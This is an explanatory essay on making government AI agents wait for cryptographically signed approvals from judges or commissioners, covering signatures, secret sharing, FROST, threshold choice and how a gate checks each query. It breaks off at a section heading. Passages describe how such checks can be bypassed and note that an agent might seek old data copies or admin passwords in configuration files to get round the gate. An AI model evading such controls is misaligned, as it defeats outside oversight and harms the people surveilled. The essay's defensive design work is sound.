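# Making government AI systems wait for a cryptographic approval from an independent authority

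## What it means to make a government AI system wait for an outside signature

A cryptographic approval lock lets a computer system carry out certain tasks only when it holds a permission digitally signed by someone outside the organisation that runs it. In government, a police force, intelligence service or ministry runs the AI system, and a judge, commissioner or panel that does not answer to that agency (the approving authority) holds the key used to sign permissions. The lock covers tasks for which many states already require outside consent, such as listening to a suspect's calls.

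At present, obtaining that consent is mostly a legal duty. An officer who searches a database without the necessary warrant breaks the law, but the search still returns results. The breach comes to light later, if at all, when an auditor reads the logs or a defence lawyer asks where the evidence came from. With a lock in place, the same search returns nothing. But the government usually owns the machine, employs the engineers who maintain it and can tell them to remove the lock. The central question is how much the lock adds to the legal duty under those conditions.

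### Keys, hashes and signatures

To make digital signatures, a signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check it. Signing also uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A signature on the hash therefore covers the entire file.

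The Schnorr scheme is a simple example of how signing works. It uses a form of arithmetic in which raising a fixed number g to a power is easy, but recovering the power from the result is, as far as anyone knows, beyond existing computers. The private key is a random number x, and the public key is y = g^x. To sign a message m, the signer picks a new random number k, computes R = g^k, hashes R and m together to get a number e, and sends R and s = k + ex. The checker recomputes e and tests whether g^s equals R · y^e. A genuine signature passes because g^(k + ex) = g^k · (g^x)^e, and the checker never learns x. Changing any word of m changes e, so the equation fails.

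A valid signature proves only that someone who could use the private key x approved this exact text. No mathematical check can establish whether the judge read the application carefully or whether the officer told the truth in it.

The judge's private key is the most valuable part of the system and should not be stored on a laptop. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs with it without releasing it. An intruder who takes over the judge's computer may be able to get false approvals from the module, but cannot copy the key and keep signing after losing access.

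A designer also has to decide what happens when the check cannot run, for example because the network is down or the approval file is corrupted. The system can either block the task, which is called failing closed, or let it proceed, which is called failing open. Failing open provides almost no protection against misuse by the agency running the system, because the agency could bypass the check by unplugging a cable. But if the system fails closed, a broken server can delay a legitimate search for a kidnapped child, which creates pressure for an emergency override.

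### From the request to the database

Suppose an agency wants an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software by itself, to work out where one named person went and whom she contacted over 30 days. The agent would use four government databases: number-plate readings, border crossings, call records and registered addresses.

The requesting official writes an application that names the person, the databases, the period and the reasons. The approving authority, here a judge, may refuse the application or narrow it, for example to three databases or ten days. If the judge consents, her hardware security module signs a short file that states the permitted task in terms a machine can compare. The official submits this file, called the signed approval, to the gate, a program or device that sits between the AI agent and the databases. The gate verifies the signature with the judge's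 public key and then compares each of the agent's queries with the approved terms. It allows a query about the named person's border crossings on day 12 but blocks the same query about that person's brother.

The judge controls the signing, but the gate and everything behind it are in the agency's own data centre. If the agent has any other connection to the border records, it can read them without a signature.

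*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which its author published after leaving Google DeepMind, already proposes the legal half of this example. It is a draft policy for companies that sell AI to governments. It would allow individualized AI analysis of anyone in the United States, or of a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere, only under legal process specific to that person from a federal or surveillance-court judge, with no exception for national security. But this is a contract standard, and the company review body that reports on compliance could not block a contract. The draft's closest equivalent to a switch is a requirement that sensitive applications run in the company's cloud, where the company rather than the judge could suspend them.

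### Checking a signature or withholding a key

The agent in the example is able to run the query, but the gate blocks it unless an approval's signature verifies. In software, this check is one conditional statement. An administrator with enough rights can bypass it without breaking any cryptography, either by deleting the statement or by replacing the judge's public key with one the agency generated, so that the gate accepts the agency's own approvals.

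Key withholding instead encrypts the records in the database and leaves the decryption key with the authority, so an engineer who removes the gate still can't read the data. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess. The same method can keep an AI model or a chip unusable until the authority supplies a secret. Key withholding is harder to remove than a signature check because the agency can't order its staff to hand over information they don't have.

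Withholding the key has limits. The agency that collected the number-plate readings had them in readable form before they were encrypted and could have kept a copy. Once the judge has released a key, she cannot take back what the agency copied while the data was readable. The agency can also stop encrypting new records at any time, so withholding the key protects data that is already encrypted much better than data the agency has yet to collect.

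Japan's wiretap law includes a form of this. Under the *Act on Communications Interception for Criminal Investigation* (1999), in Japanese Law Translation's version as amended to 2019, a judge may permit interception through a specially designed computer, and court officials then create the keys. The telephone company receives the key that encrypts the calls. The police receive the matching key, which technical measures make usable only on the machine designated for them. That machine must automatically encrypt a recording of everything the officers hear. The recording goes to a judge, and court officials keep the key that opens it. When police use this equipment, the Act does not require the usual witness from the telephone company or local government to attend the wiretap.

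This arrangement depends on the telephone company, which carries the calls and would have to turn away officers who came without a warrant. In the running example, the agency already holds all four databases, so there is no company in between to refuse it access.

### Who gives consent now

Britain's model is the double lock, under which a minister's surveillance warrant also needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Section 19 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a Secretary of State issue an interception warrant if she considers it necessary and proportionate, considers the safeguards on disclosure satisfactory and, unless she sees an urgent need, has a Commissioner's approval. Under section 23, the Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles that a court applies in judicial review, with enough care to meet the Act's privacy duties. A Commissioner who refuses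 must give written reasons, and the minister may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to approve the warrant. Because one Commissioner's refusal need not be final, a gate built for this system would also have to accept the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's signature.

The double lock does not cover the call records in the example, which count as communications data. According to the *Authorisations* page of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the office itself decides on police requests for such data, without a minister's involvement.

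In the United States the comparable body is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978. The Chief Justice designates eleven federal district judges to sit on it part-time, and they hear the government's applications in closed session, usually with no opposing party. The court's own figures partly contradict its reputation as a rubber stamp. FISC's *About the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* lists 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical search in 2023–2024. The judges denied 29 of these in full or in part and substantially modified another 135, together about one in four. The modifications matter more than the denials to anyone designing a gate, because a judge who shortens the period or adds a reporting duty needs an approval format that can include the condition.

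Some of the court's approvals do not concern a particular person. Under Section 702 of the surveillance statute, which covers foreigners abroad, the judges review certifications and general procedures rather than ruling on each target. A gate can enforce only what an approval specifies, so it could not check the name in a query against a signed approval of this kind. In 2009, by contrast, the court made the National Security Agency seek its approval for each query of one store of telephone records.

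### Locks that governments have built or proposed

Georgia introduced an electronic approval step for wiretapping and removed it two years later. Leaks in 2012 had exposed a huge store of illegal recordings of people's private lives, and reform became an election promise. The "two-key" system took effect on 31 March 2015. Agenda.ge's *Two-key surveillance system launches in Georgia* (2015) reported that the authorities had to apply to the Personal Data Protection Inspector and could begin surveillance only after the Inspector consented electronically. Campaigners had wanted the telecommunications companies and the courts to hold the key. The government insisted on keeping its own direct access, arguing that telling the companies in advance could leak operations.

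The Inspector's key applied only to telephone wiretaps, which made up 9.7 per cent of all secret investigative actions in 2016, according to Beraia and Iakobidze's *Regulating Secret Surveillance in Georgia* (2017). Turashvili and Iakobidze noted that the security services still had the technical capacity to bypass both the courts and the Inspector. In April 2016 the Constitutional Court found the State Security Service's direct access to the networks unconstitutional. Parliament responded in March 2017 by giving the surveillance work to a new agency under that same service and ending the Inspector's power to issue electronic permits, overriding a presidential veto to do so. The Inspector kept the power to halt an operation through the electronic system, but surveillance no longer waits for the Inspector's approval.

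In Sweden, an inspectorate makes sure the signals intelligence agency can physically connect only to the communication links its permit covers, as the European Court of Human Rights describes in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Japan's court-made keys depend on a warrant, but on 28 July 2026 a panel of the ruling party proposed letting administrative agencies intercept private communications for security purposes without one, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Eyes Warrantless Communications Interception for Security*.

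These controls all apply to wiretapping and signals intelligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for AI agents in which an independent registry ties each AI system to a legally responsible person, and software evaluates machine-readable legal terms at the moment the agent acts. The paper argues for involving outsiders on the grounds that rules written by the deploying organisation alone can limit what an agent can access but cannot settle the authority under which it acts. The case for an outside signature is similar. The architecture is still a design, and the paper lists a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

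### Four adversaries

How well a signature requirement works depends on whom it has to stop. The easiest case is a single rogue official who wants to look up a former partner or a local journalist. He has a login but no control over the signature check, so an ordinary check will stop him unless he lies convincingly in the application. Senior officials are harder to stop if they can order new tools, because they can then avoid the check on the old ones. In April 2017, a Georgian appeal court upheld abuse-of-office verdicts against a former deputy interior minister and two former leaders of a security department. Beraia and Iakobidze report that the department had secretly commissioned its own program for getting into computers and recording conversations near them.

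The whole executive, meaning ministers, agency heads and engineers acting together, is far harder to guard against. It can rebuild the gate, appoint a compliant authority or get the law changed, as happened in Georgia. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains why this threat matters more once AI does the work of officials and soldiers. People in those jobs sometimes refuse unlawful orders or stall, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024, and the AI systems that replace them may not. Forethought mentions multi-party authorization as a possible safeguard for autonomous weapons. A signature check maintained by the executive's own engineers offers poor protection here, though removing it at least requires somebody to give the order and somebody to carry it out.

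An outside intruder may want to steal the data or forge approvals. Withholding the decryption key helps against theft even if the judge approves every application, because stolen records are useless while they stay encrypted. But the judge's signing service becomes a new target. If the system blocks searches whenever it can't get a signature, an attacker who disables the service stops every lawful search in the country that depends on it.

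Even without malice, an agent told to finish a profile may try to get around the gate by finding an old copy of the border records or an administrator's password in a configuration file. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. They also mention a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The gate therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot alter, and the agent must never hold credentials that bypass it. The agent could still influence the approval if the agency also uses it to draft applications, because the judge would then be relying on text written by the system she is supposed to restrain.

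## How the power to approve can be split among several signers

In the running example, approval depends on one judge's key, which an intruder could misuse or the judge could lose. Owners of cryptocurrency have the same problem, because whoever holds the key to an account can spend the money in it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, links that risk to a shift towards schemes in which several parties hold a key jointly. A panel of judges or commissioners could use the same schemes. Cryptographers have proved, under stated assumptions, how many members of such a panel an attacker would have to corrupt.

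### Sharing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each person a single number, called a share. It splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them are enough to recover it, but t − 1 reveal nothing about it.

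The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three commissioners should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Commissioner 1 receives f(1) = 10. Commissioner 2 receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and commissioner 3 receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody.

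Commissioners 1 and 2 can recover the secret by finding the line's slope and following it back to x = 0. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the height changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. The height at x = 0 is then 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret. Commissioners 2 and 3 find the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Commissioners 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their heights differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

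Commissioner 1 alone knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, her share leaves every secret as likely as it was before, and a faster computer would not help her. Shamir's scheme is stronger in this respect than a digital signature, which is safe only as long as nobody can do a certain calculation.

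Three points determine a parabola, so a 3-of-5 scheme adds a squared term with another random coefficient. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number more than 70 digits long.

Shamir noted that the dealer can also replace everyone's shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new random line through the same point at x = 0. A thief who steals one share before the change and another after it cannot combine them. But old shares from the same issue still work together, so retired commissioners could recover the key if enough of them kept theirs. Each commissioner must therefore destroy her share when she leaves.

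### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives insert their cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device briefly holds the whole key. If an agency's engineers maintained a device like this for a panel of commissioners, one of them could alter it to save a copy of the key and then sign without the commissioners. A threshold signature avoids rebuilding the key. At least t of the n key-share holders must take part, and they produce a single signature without bringing their shares together.

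The key also has to be created without anyone learning it. If a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out shares, the dealer knows it. In distributed key generation, each holder instead acts as the dealer for one part of the key. Suppose the three commissioners secretly choose the lines 2 + x, 1 + 5x and 4 + 8x. Each sends every colleague the height of her line at that colleague's number. Commissioner 1 has 3 from her own line and receives 6 and 1, which add up to 10. Her colleagues' totals are 2 and 5. These are the shares from the earlier example, because the three lines add up to 7 + 3x, but nobody has seen the key, 7. To stop a commissioner from sending inconsistent numbers, each also publishes g raised to each of her two coefficients, which lets the others check what they received without learning her line.

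The best-documented method for the signing itself is FROST, specified in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024). FROST uses the fact that a Shamir secret can be recovered as a weighted sum of shares. For commissioners 1 and 2, whose shares are 10 and 2, the weights are 2 and −1, and 2 · 10 − 1 · 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. In a Schnorr signature, s = k + ex, the private key x is only multiplied by e and added to k. Each commissioner can therefore multiply her own weighted share by e, and the parts add up to the signature.

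A coordinator, a computer that passes messages and holds no secrets, runs the exchange:

1. In round one, each participating commissioner's device picks two fresh random numbers, d and b, and sends the coordinator g^d and g^b.
2. In round two, the coordinator sends every participant the text to sign and the full list of values from round one. Each device hashes the group's public key, the text, the list and its own number to get a binding factor r. Its contribution to the random number k is d + b · r.
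3. From the public values, each device computes R = g^k without learning k, and hashes R, the public key and the text to get e.
4. Each device returns its contribution to k, plus e times its weighted key share. The coordinator adds up these answers to get s, and should check the signature before releasing it.

Using the small numbers from before, suppose commissioners 1 and 2 contribute 4 and 5 to k, so k is 9, and suppose e is 3. Commissioner 1 returns 4 + 3 · 2 · 10 = 64, which is 9 modulo 11. Commissioner 2 returns 5 − 3 · 1 · 2 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. These add up to 19, which is 8 modulo 11. One person holding the whole key would have computed 9 + 3 · 7 = 30, which is also 8 modulo 11. If g is 2 and the powers are taken modulo 23, the public key is 13 and R is 6. The gate computes 2^8 and 6 · 13^3 and gets a remainder of 3 for both, so the signature is valid, even though no device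 has held the whole key, 7.

The binding factor blocks a known attack on earlier schemes, in which a dishonest participant opened many signing sessions at once and combined the answers into a signature on a text that nobody had approved. It makes each answer work only for one text and one list of participants. A device that used the random numbers d and b twice could expose its key share, so Connolly and colleagues require it to delete them after one signature.

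A FROST run fails if any chosen participant sends a wrong answer or stops responding. The coordinator can identify who sent a wrong answer and start again without her, but the protocol cannot identify a participant who stays silent, so the surrounding software must detect this. A dishonest coordinator can block signing but cannot forge a signature. The agency could therefore run the coordinator itself without gaining the power to approve its own searches, as long as the commissioners read what they sign. The coordinator supplies the text, so a commissioner whose device showed her only the agency's summary could approve text she had never seen.

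### One joint signature or several separate ones

Ordinary signatures are enough for a panel to make decisions together. Each commissioner could have her own key, and the gate could require valid signatures from three of them. A signature of the common Ed25519 type is 64 bytes long, so three add almost nothing to the size of an approval. The commissioners can also sign hours apart without a coordinator.

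Separate signatures show who approved a search, but a FROST signature looks the same whichever three commissioners made it. Connolly and colleagues designed it to pass the same check as an ordinary signature. Hiding the signers protects commissioners from an official who wants to know which members of the panel are cooperative. But a court that later finds an approval unlawful would have to rely on the coordinator's records to learn who gave it. I think losing the names is a serious drawback for a public body that owes reasons for its decisions.

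With a joint signature, the gate in the agency's data centre needs only one public key, which can stay the same when a commissioner retires and the others issue new shares. Any change to that key is then a warning sign. With separate signatures, the gate's list of accepted keys changes whenever the panel does, and an agency that maintains the list could slip in its own key during a routine update.

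Official standards for joint signing are still some way off. RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group and states that it is not a standard. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for federal agencies, issued a call for threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks teams for detailed specifications, open-source code and test results, which outside experts can then examine. The call is meant to produce reference material and a first report in about 2027, and any standard would come later. Teams had to present a preview before a full submission. NIST's project page lists 60 previews, including FROST, from three rounds, the last ending on 13 October 2026. Full submissions were originally due on 19 October, but the page says that NIST will confirm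 the dates only after the third round.

FROST will also need replacing eventually, because a large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. By 2035, NIST plans to disallow its own signature standards that have this weakness. At least three of the previews propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. Commissioners who sign separately could already use ordinary ML-DSA.

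### Requiring both the agency and the commissioners

The search in the running example should need consent from both the agency and the commissioners, so the policy could be the agency's signature AND the signatures of 3 of 5 commissioners. The agency's signature identifies the official who takes responsibility for the request, and requiring it prevents the commissioners, or somebody who has stolen their keys, from starting a search on their own. Both sides must sign the same file. Otherwise the agency could attach the commissioners' consent for ten days of border records to a request for a year of call records.

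If all six parties were in one pool and any four could approve, four commissioners could approve a search that the agency never requested. A single pool would be worse if the agency spread its side over three officials and the rule was meant to require two of them and three commissioners. In a pool of eight with a threshold of five, the three officials would need only two commissioners, and the five commissioners could approve a search without any official.

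Shamir suggested giving important people extra shares. In his example, the company's president holds three and can sign a cheque alone. Extra shares solve the simpler case. If the agency holds three shares, each commissioner holds one and the threshold is six, the agency needs three commissioners, and the commissioners can't approve anything without the agency. Extra shares can't solve the case with three officials. Suppose each official holds *a* shares and each commissioner holds *b*. Two officials with three commissioners must reach the threshold, but three officials with two commissioners must not, so 3*a* + 2*b* is less than 2*a* + 3*b*, which means *a* is less than *b*. One official with all five commissioners must also fall short, so *a* + 5*b* is less than 2*a* + 3*b*, which means *a* is more than 2*b*. No positive numbers satisfy both conditions. Giving people on the same side different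 numbers of shares doesn't help either.

The remedy is to keep two separate quorums, each with its own public key, and have the gate require both signatures. This also fits Britain's double lock, where neither the minister nor the Judicial Commissioner can sign in the other's place.

### Judges who decide and custodians who guard

Splitting a signing key among several people can divide either the decision to approve or only the custody of the key. In one design, five commissioners read each application, and at least three must approve it. In the other, one judge decides, and several custodians guard the key without considering whether the search is justified.

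The first design requires changes to the law as well as the software, because surveillance statutes usually leave the decision to a single judge or commissioner. It also multiplies the work, since the 637 applications that the US surveillance court received in 2023–2024 would have required at least 1,911 readings. In return, an agency would have to mislead three judges instead of one, though all three may rely on the same misleading application.

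In the second design, the custodians might be a court registry, an auditor's office and a university, each holding a share of the key in a hardware security module. They would contribute to a signature only after confirming that the assigned judge had approved the exact text being signed. Connolly and colleagues recommend a check of this sort so that share-holders don't automatically sign whatever they receive. The design prevents any one custodian from misusing the key. It does little about a judge who approves everything or a thief who has her login, unless the custodians also confirm each decision with her through a separate channel.

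*ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, states that meeting a signing threshold never substitutes for authority to make a business payment. The company has a commercial interest, but the distinction also holds for warrants. When three custodians contribute their shares to a signature, that is no evidence that they thought the search was lawful. Treating a valid signature as proof of legal authority would therefore overstate what a cryptographic lock does.

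### How many signers to require

A higher threshold makes misuse harder and delay more likely. Suppose there are five signers, independent of one another. Each is reachable with probability 0.9 when a request arrives, and each has a 0.05 probability of being compromised during a year by theft, bribery or threats. The chance that at least three are reachable is 10 · 0.9³ · 0.1² + 5 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991. Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 and 0.1 with 0.95 gives the chance that at least three are compromised during the year.

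| Signatures required | Enough signers reachable | Enough signers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, no panel | 90% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

On these assumptions, 3 of 5 does better than a single judge in both columns. Out of 1,000 requests, about 9 would have to wait for a signer, compared with 100 for the single judge and 410 if all five had to sign. Requiring only 1 of 5 is the most dangerous choice because an attacker can target the weakest of the five signers. A rule that lowered the number of required signers in a crisis would move the system towards 1 of 5.

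Requiring the agency's signature as well improves these odds only against outsiders. If an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of also stealing the agency's key, his chance of success falls from 0.12 to about 0.006 per cent. The adversary that matters most here is an agency that wants to misuse its own system, and its chance stays at 0.12 per cent because it already has that key.

Even that figure assumes that signers are compromised independently, which is hard to believe for five officials of one state. One minister may appoint them all and control their budget, and their devices may come from one supplier. If there is also a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event that compromises all five together, such as a hidden flaw in that supplier's devices, the risk rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent for 3 of 5, and from almost nothing to 1.0 per cent for 5 of 5. Requiring all five signatures instead of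 three would then reduce the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while making 40 per cent of requests wait. In the extreme case, where whatever compromises one signer compromises them all, the risk is 5 per cent at every threshold in the table, the same as for a single judge. Beyond a modest quorum, choosing signers with different employers, appointers and equipment reduces the risk more than raising the threshold does.

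The same reasoning applies to reachability. A network failure that cuts off one commissioner may cut off all of them.

An attacker can also corrupt signers one at a time, choosing the next target after seeing who has signed. Cryptographers call this adaptive corruption. Proving a scheme safe against it is harder than proving it safe against a fixed set of dishonest signers. Brandão and Peralta therefore require teams to prove security against participants who actively break the protocol, but only to give a technical argument for security against adaptive corruption. Teams must also discuss how a system could recover from compromised shares. Reissuing shares regularly, as Shamir proposed, forces the attacker to collect enough of them before the next change.

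### What the proofs guarantee

FROST's security proofs establish unforgeability, meaning that an attacker has no realistic chance of producing a valid signature on a new text, even if he can obtain signatures on any other texts he likes, control the coordinator and corrupt up to t − 1 signers. The proofs show that a successful forger could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. For a 3-of-5 panel, a valid signature on a new text therefore requires at least three key shares.

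According to Connolly and colleagues, this holds only if the holders generated and distributed the shares securely, the underlying mathematical problem remains hard to solve, and the hash function behaves as the proofs assume. Badly written software can defeat even a sound protocol, for example if the time a device takes to sign leaks information about its share. The protocol also can't distinguish a signature that a commissioner gives under threat from one given willingly.

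The proofs cover which signatures can exist, but not what happens once a signature reaches the agency, including whether the gate checks it. An engineer can still remove that check, however many commissioners hold shares of the key.

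## How a signed approval is written and checked before an AI agent acts

The gate compares every query with the approval, so the text a judge signs has to be far more exact than an ordinary warrant. In 2026, researchers and companies published several designs for such texts, mostly for businesses that want to limit their own AI agents. None of these designs involves a judge, but together they contain most of what a judge's approval would need.

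### The fields of an approval

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design from the Italian company Hyperlabs, gives the fullest list of fields. It centres on the mandate, a signed file that lists what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Racioppi modelled it on the civil-law contract that lets one person act in another's name. The table shows the mandate's fields, filled in for the search in the running example. Here the judge has approved three of the four databases and left out the registered addresses.

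| Field | Content in Mandato | Entry in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that no other mandate has | 0381 |
| Principal | The person or body the agent acts for, with proof of identity | The agency, through the requesting official |
| Agent | Its keys, a fingerprint of the installed software and the model version | The agency's search agent |
| Permitted tools | Names from the list that the tool server publishes | Number-plate, border and call-record searches |
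| Parameter limits | Tests on the details of each call | Person 4471; records from 1 to 30 September |
| Oversight class | Automatic, needs confirmation, or forbidden | Automatic, except that call records need confirmation |
| Quota | Limits on the rate or the total | 200 queries |
| Conditions | Time of day, session, declared purpose | One named investigation |
| Validity | Start and end | 5 October, 10:00, to 7 October, 10:00 |
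| Delegation | Whether other agents may use part of the mandate | None |
| Signature | The principal's signature over all the other fields | The agency's and the judge's |

Only the principal signs Racioppi's mandate. In the running example, that would let the agency authorise itself, so the judge also signs the same text.

Racioppi allows only a few kinds of parameter test: a value must equal another, belong to a list, fall within a range, start with certain characters, or be present or absent. This keeps each decision simple enough to explain in one line per test. It also limits what a judge can express, which is a problem when a search leads to people who were unknown when she signed the approval.

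### How the gate decides

Mandato's rule has three outcomes. The system permits a call that the mandate covers and marks as automatic. If the mandate covers the call but asks for confirmation, the system escalates it, holding it until a person has reviewed it alongside the clause that covers it. The system denies everything else, including calls under an expired mandate, calls to an unknown tool and calls with a signature it cannot verify. No language model takes part in the decision. If this rule were used as a lock on a government agency's AI system, the person who confirms escalated calls would have to work for the judge, because otherwise the agency would be confirming its own searches.

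Mandato's gate is a proxy that the agent connects to as if it were the tool server. The real servers accept connections only from a program that holds the proxy's certificate, so the agent can't bypass the proxy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, instead describes approval checkpoints in the agent's harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. Checkpoints there are weaker if the agent can alter the harness.

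Racioppi reports no measurements. The system was still being built, and the paper includes a plan for evaluating it. One target is to keep the added delay within 5 per cent of a tool's typical running time for 95 per cent of automatic decisions.

### Making every computer read the same text

A signature covers a file's exact bytes. The fragments {"person":4471,"day":12} and {"day": 12, "person": 4471} mean the same thing, but they have different hashes, so a signature on one fails on the other. The judge's device and the gate therefore need a canonical encoding, a set of rules that produces the same bytes for the same content. These rules can include sorting the fields and removing optional spaces. RFC 8785 defines such rules for JSON, the format used here.

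The opposite mistake, in which two programs read the same file differently, is more dangerous. If a file contains the field "person" twice, first with 4471 and then with 4472, some programs use the first value and others the last. The judge could see one name on her screen while the gate enforces another. The encoding rules should require both devices to reject a file that repeats a field.

An approval also needs protection against reuse. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a design in which every request contains a timestamp and a nonce, a number meant to be used only once. The gateway stores each nonce it accepts and rejects any request that repeats one. This works for a single request, but the running example allows up to 200 queries under one approval. In that case, the nonce can identify the approval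 in the gate's records, while each query carries its own serial number and the agent's signature.

### One query allowed and one refused

Suppose the agent wants to know whether person 4471 crossed the border on 12 September. It has already made 16 queries.

1. The agent sends the approval and query number 17, which it signs with its own key.
2. The gate puts the approval into canonical form, hashes it and verifies the signatures of the official and the judge with public keys it already holds.
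3. It verifies the agent's signature and confirms that it has not seen number 17 before. Somebody who has copied the approval but lacks the agent's key gets no further.
4. It checks that the time is between the start and end of the approval's validity, and that the judge has not withdrawn the approval.
5. It compares the database, the person and the date with the approved terms. All three match, so it raises the count to 17 out of 200.
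6. The gate itself logs in to the border database, runs the query and returns the rows to the agent. It then adds the decision to a log.

The agent next sends the same query about the woman's brother, person 4472. The approval is still genuine and has not expired, so the query passes the first four steps. At step 5 the gate finds 4472 where the approval requires 4471, so it refuses the query without contacting the database and logs the refusal.

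### How long the checks take

Checking a signed approval is fast. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built and timed signed files, which he calls invocation-bound capability tokens, that an agent presents with each request. His simpler format is 356 bytes, and a Rust program verifies it in 0.049 milliseconds on average. In a test with two language-model agents, creating, passing on and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of the 2.7-second total, and the models' running time made up nearly all the rest. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so a gate that has to reach other machines, for example to fetch a list of withdrawn approvals, would take longer.

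Prakash's longer format lets an agent pass part of its authority to another agent. The first agent adds a signed block that can narrow the permission but never widen it. In the running example, the main agent could pass the border search to a helper without going back to the judge, and the helper still couldn't open the call records. The token would also show who passed the authority to whom.

Prakash also ran six scripted attacks 100 times each, including one with an expired token and one that requested a tool the permission didn't cover. The software refused all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens already stopped four of the six attacks. The result confirms that the software follows its own rules, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle attacks its author didn't think of.

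A token gives permission before an agent acts. The action certificate in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) is instead a record that grows as the action proceeds. It covers an initial check, the opening of the record, the agent's assumptions, any human approval and the outcome. It also records whether the approval could have stopped the action. Some systems pause an agent until a person agrees, while others import the evidence after the agent has acted. Both can produce a file containing the word "approved", but only a system that pauses the agent can prevent an unapproved action. A court inspecting a government gate should therefore ask when the check happened as well as whether an approval exists.

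Wang reports an average delay of 0.35 milliseconds and a correct decision in all 96 test cases. He works for the company behind the software, and the test cases are not public. The cases came from 24 templates that he replayed on four types of system, so they are less varied than 96 separately written cases would be.

### Proving that a request complies without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use such proofs to tie together the agent, its exact request, the circumstances of the request, and a policy that the request satisfies. The proof should fail if any of these is changed.

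Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how a policy becomes something a proof system can handle. He translates it into a formula that equals zero when the policy holds and is positive when it doesn't. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Number the databases 1 for number plates, 2 for border crossings, 3 for call records and 4 for addresses. For a query about person *p* in database *d*, part of the judge's approval then becomes

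(*p* − 4471)² + (*d* − 1)² · (*d* − 2)² · (*d* − 3)².

The border query about person 4471 gives 0. The same query about her brother gives 1, and an address search about person 4471 gives 3² · 2² · 1² = 36. A cryptographic proof can show that the result is 0 while keeping *p* and *d* secret. Gabbay gives no benchmarks.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype that covers only part of their model. It ties a proof to the agent and to a hash of the agent's plan, and checks one fixed policy. The gateway separately rejects repeated nonces. The prototype does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances or to a named version of the policy, and it provides no evidence of what the agent does afterwards. Making a proof took about 0.35 seconds on a desktop computer, and checking it took about 0.31. Both times include starting the program for each run, so a continuously running service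 should be faster.

Two details would worry a court relying on this prototype. Its proof consists of 531 basic equations, but computing a SHA-256 hash inside a proof normally takes tens of thousands, so the software probably hashes the plan separately. If it does, the proof alone may not guarantee that the published hash came from the plan it checked. The proof system also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the setup's secret numbers could forge proofs, so the agency must not run the setup alone. The two researchers list the setup as a trust assumption and note that nobody has independently audited the design.

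Secrecy is of little use at the gate in the running example, because the gate has to read the query to run it. Secrecy could help an outside inspector confirm that each search had an approval without learning the suspects' names.

### When the database runs a different query

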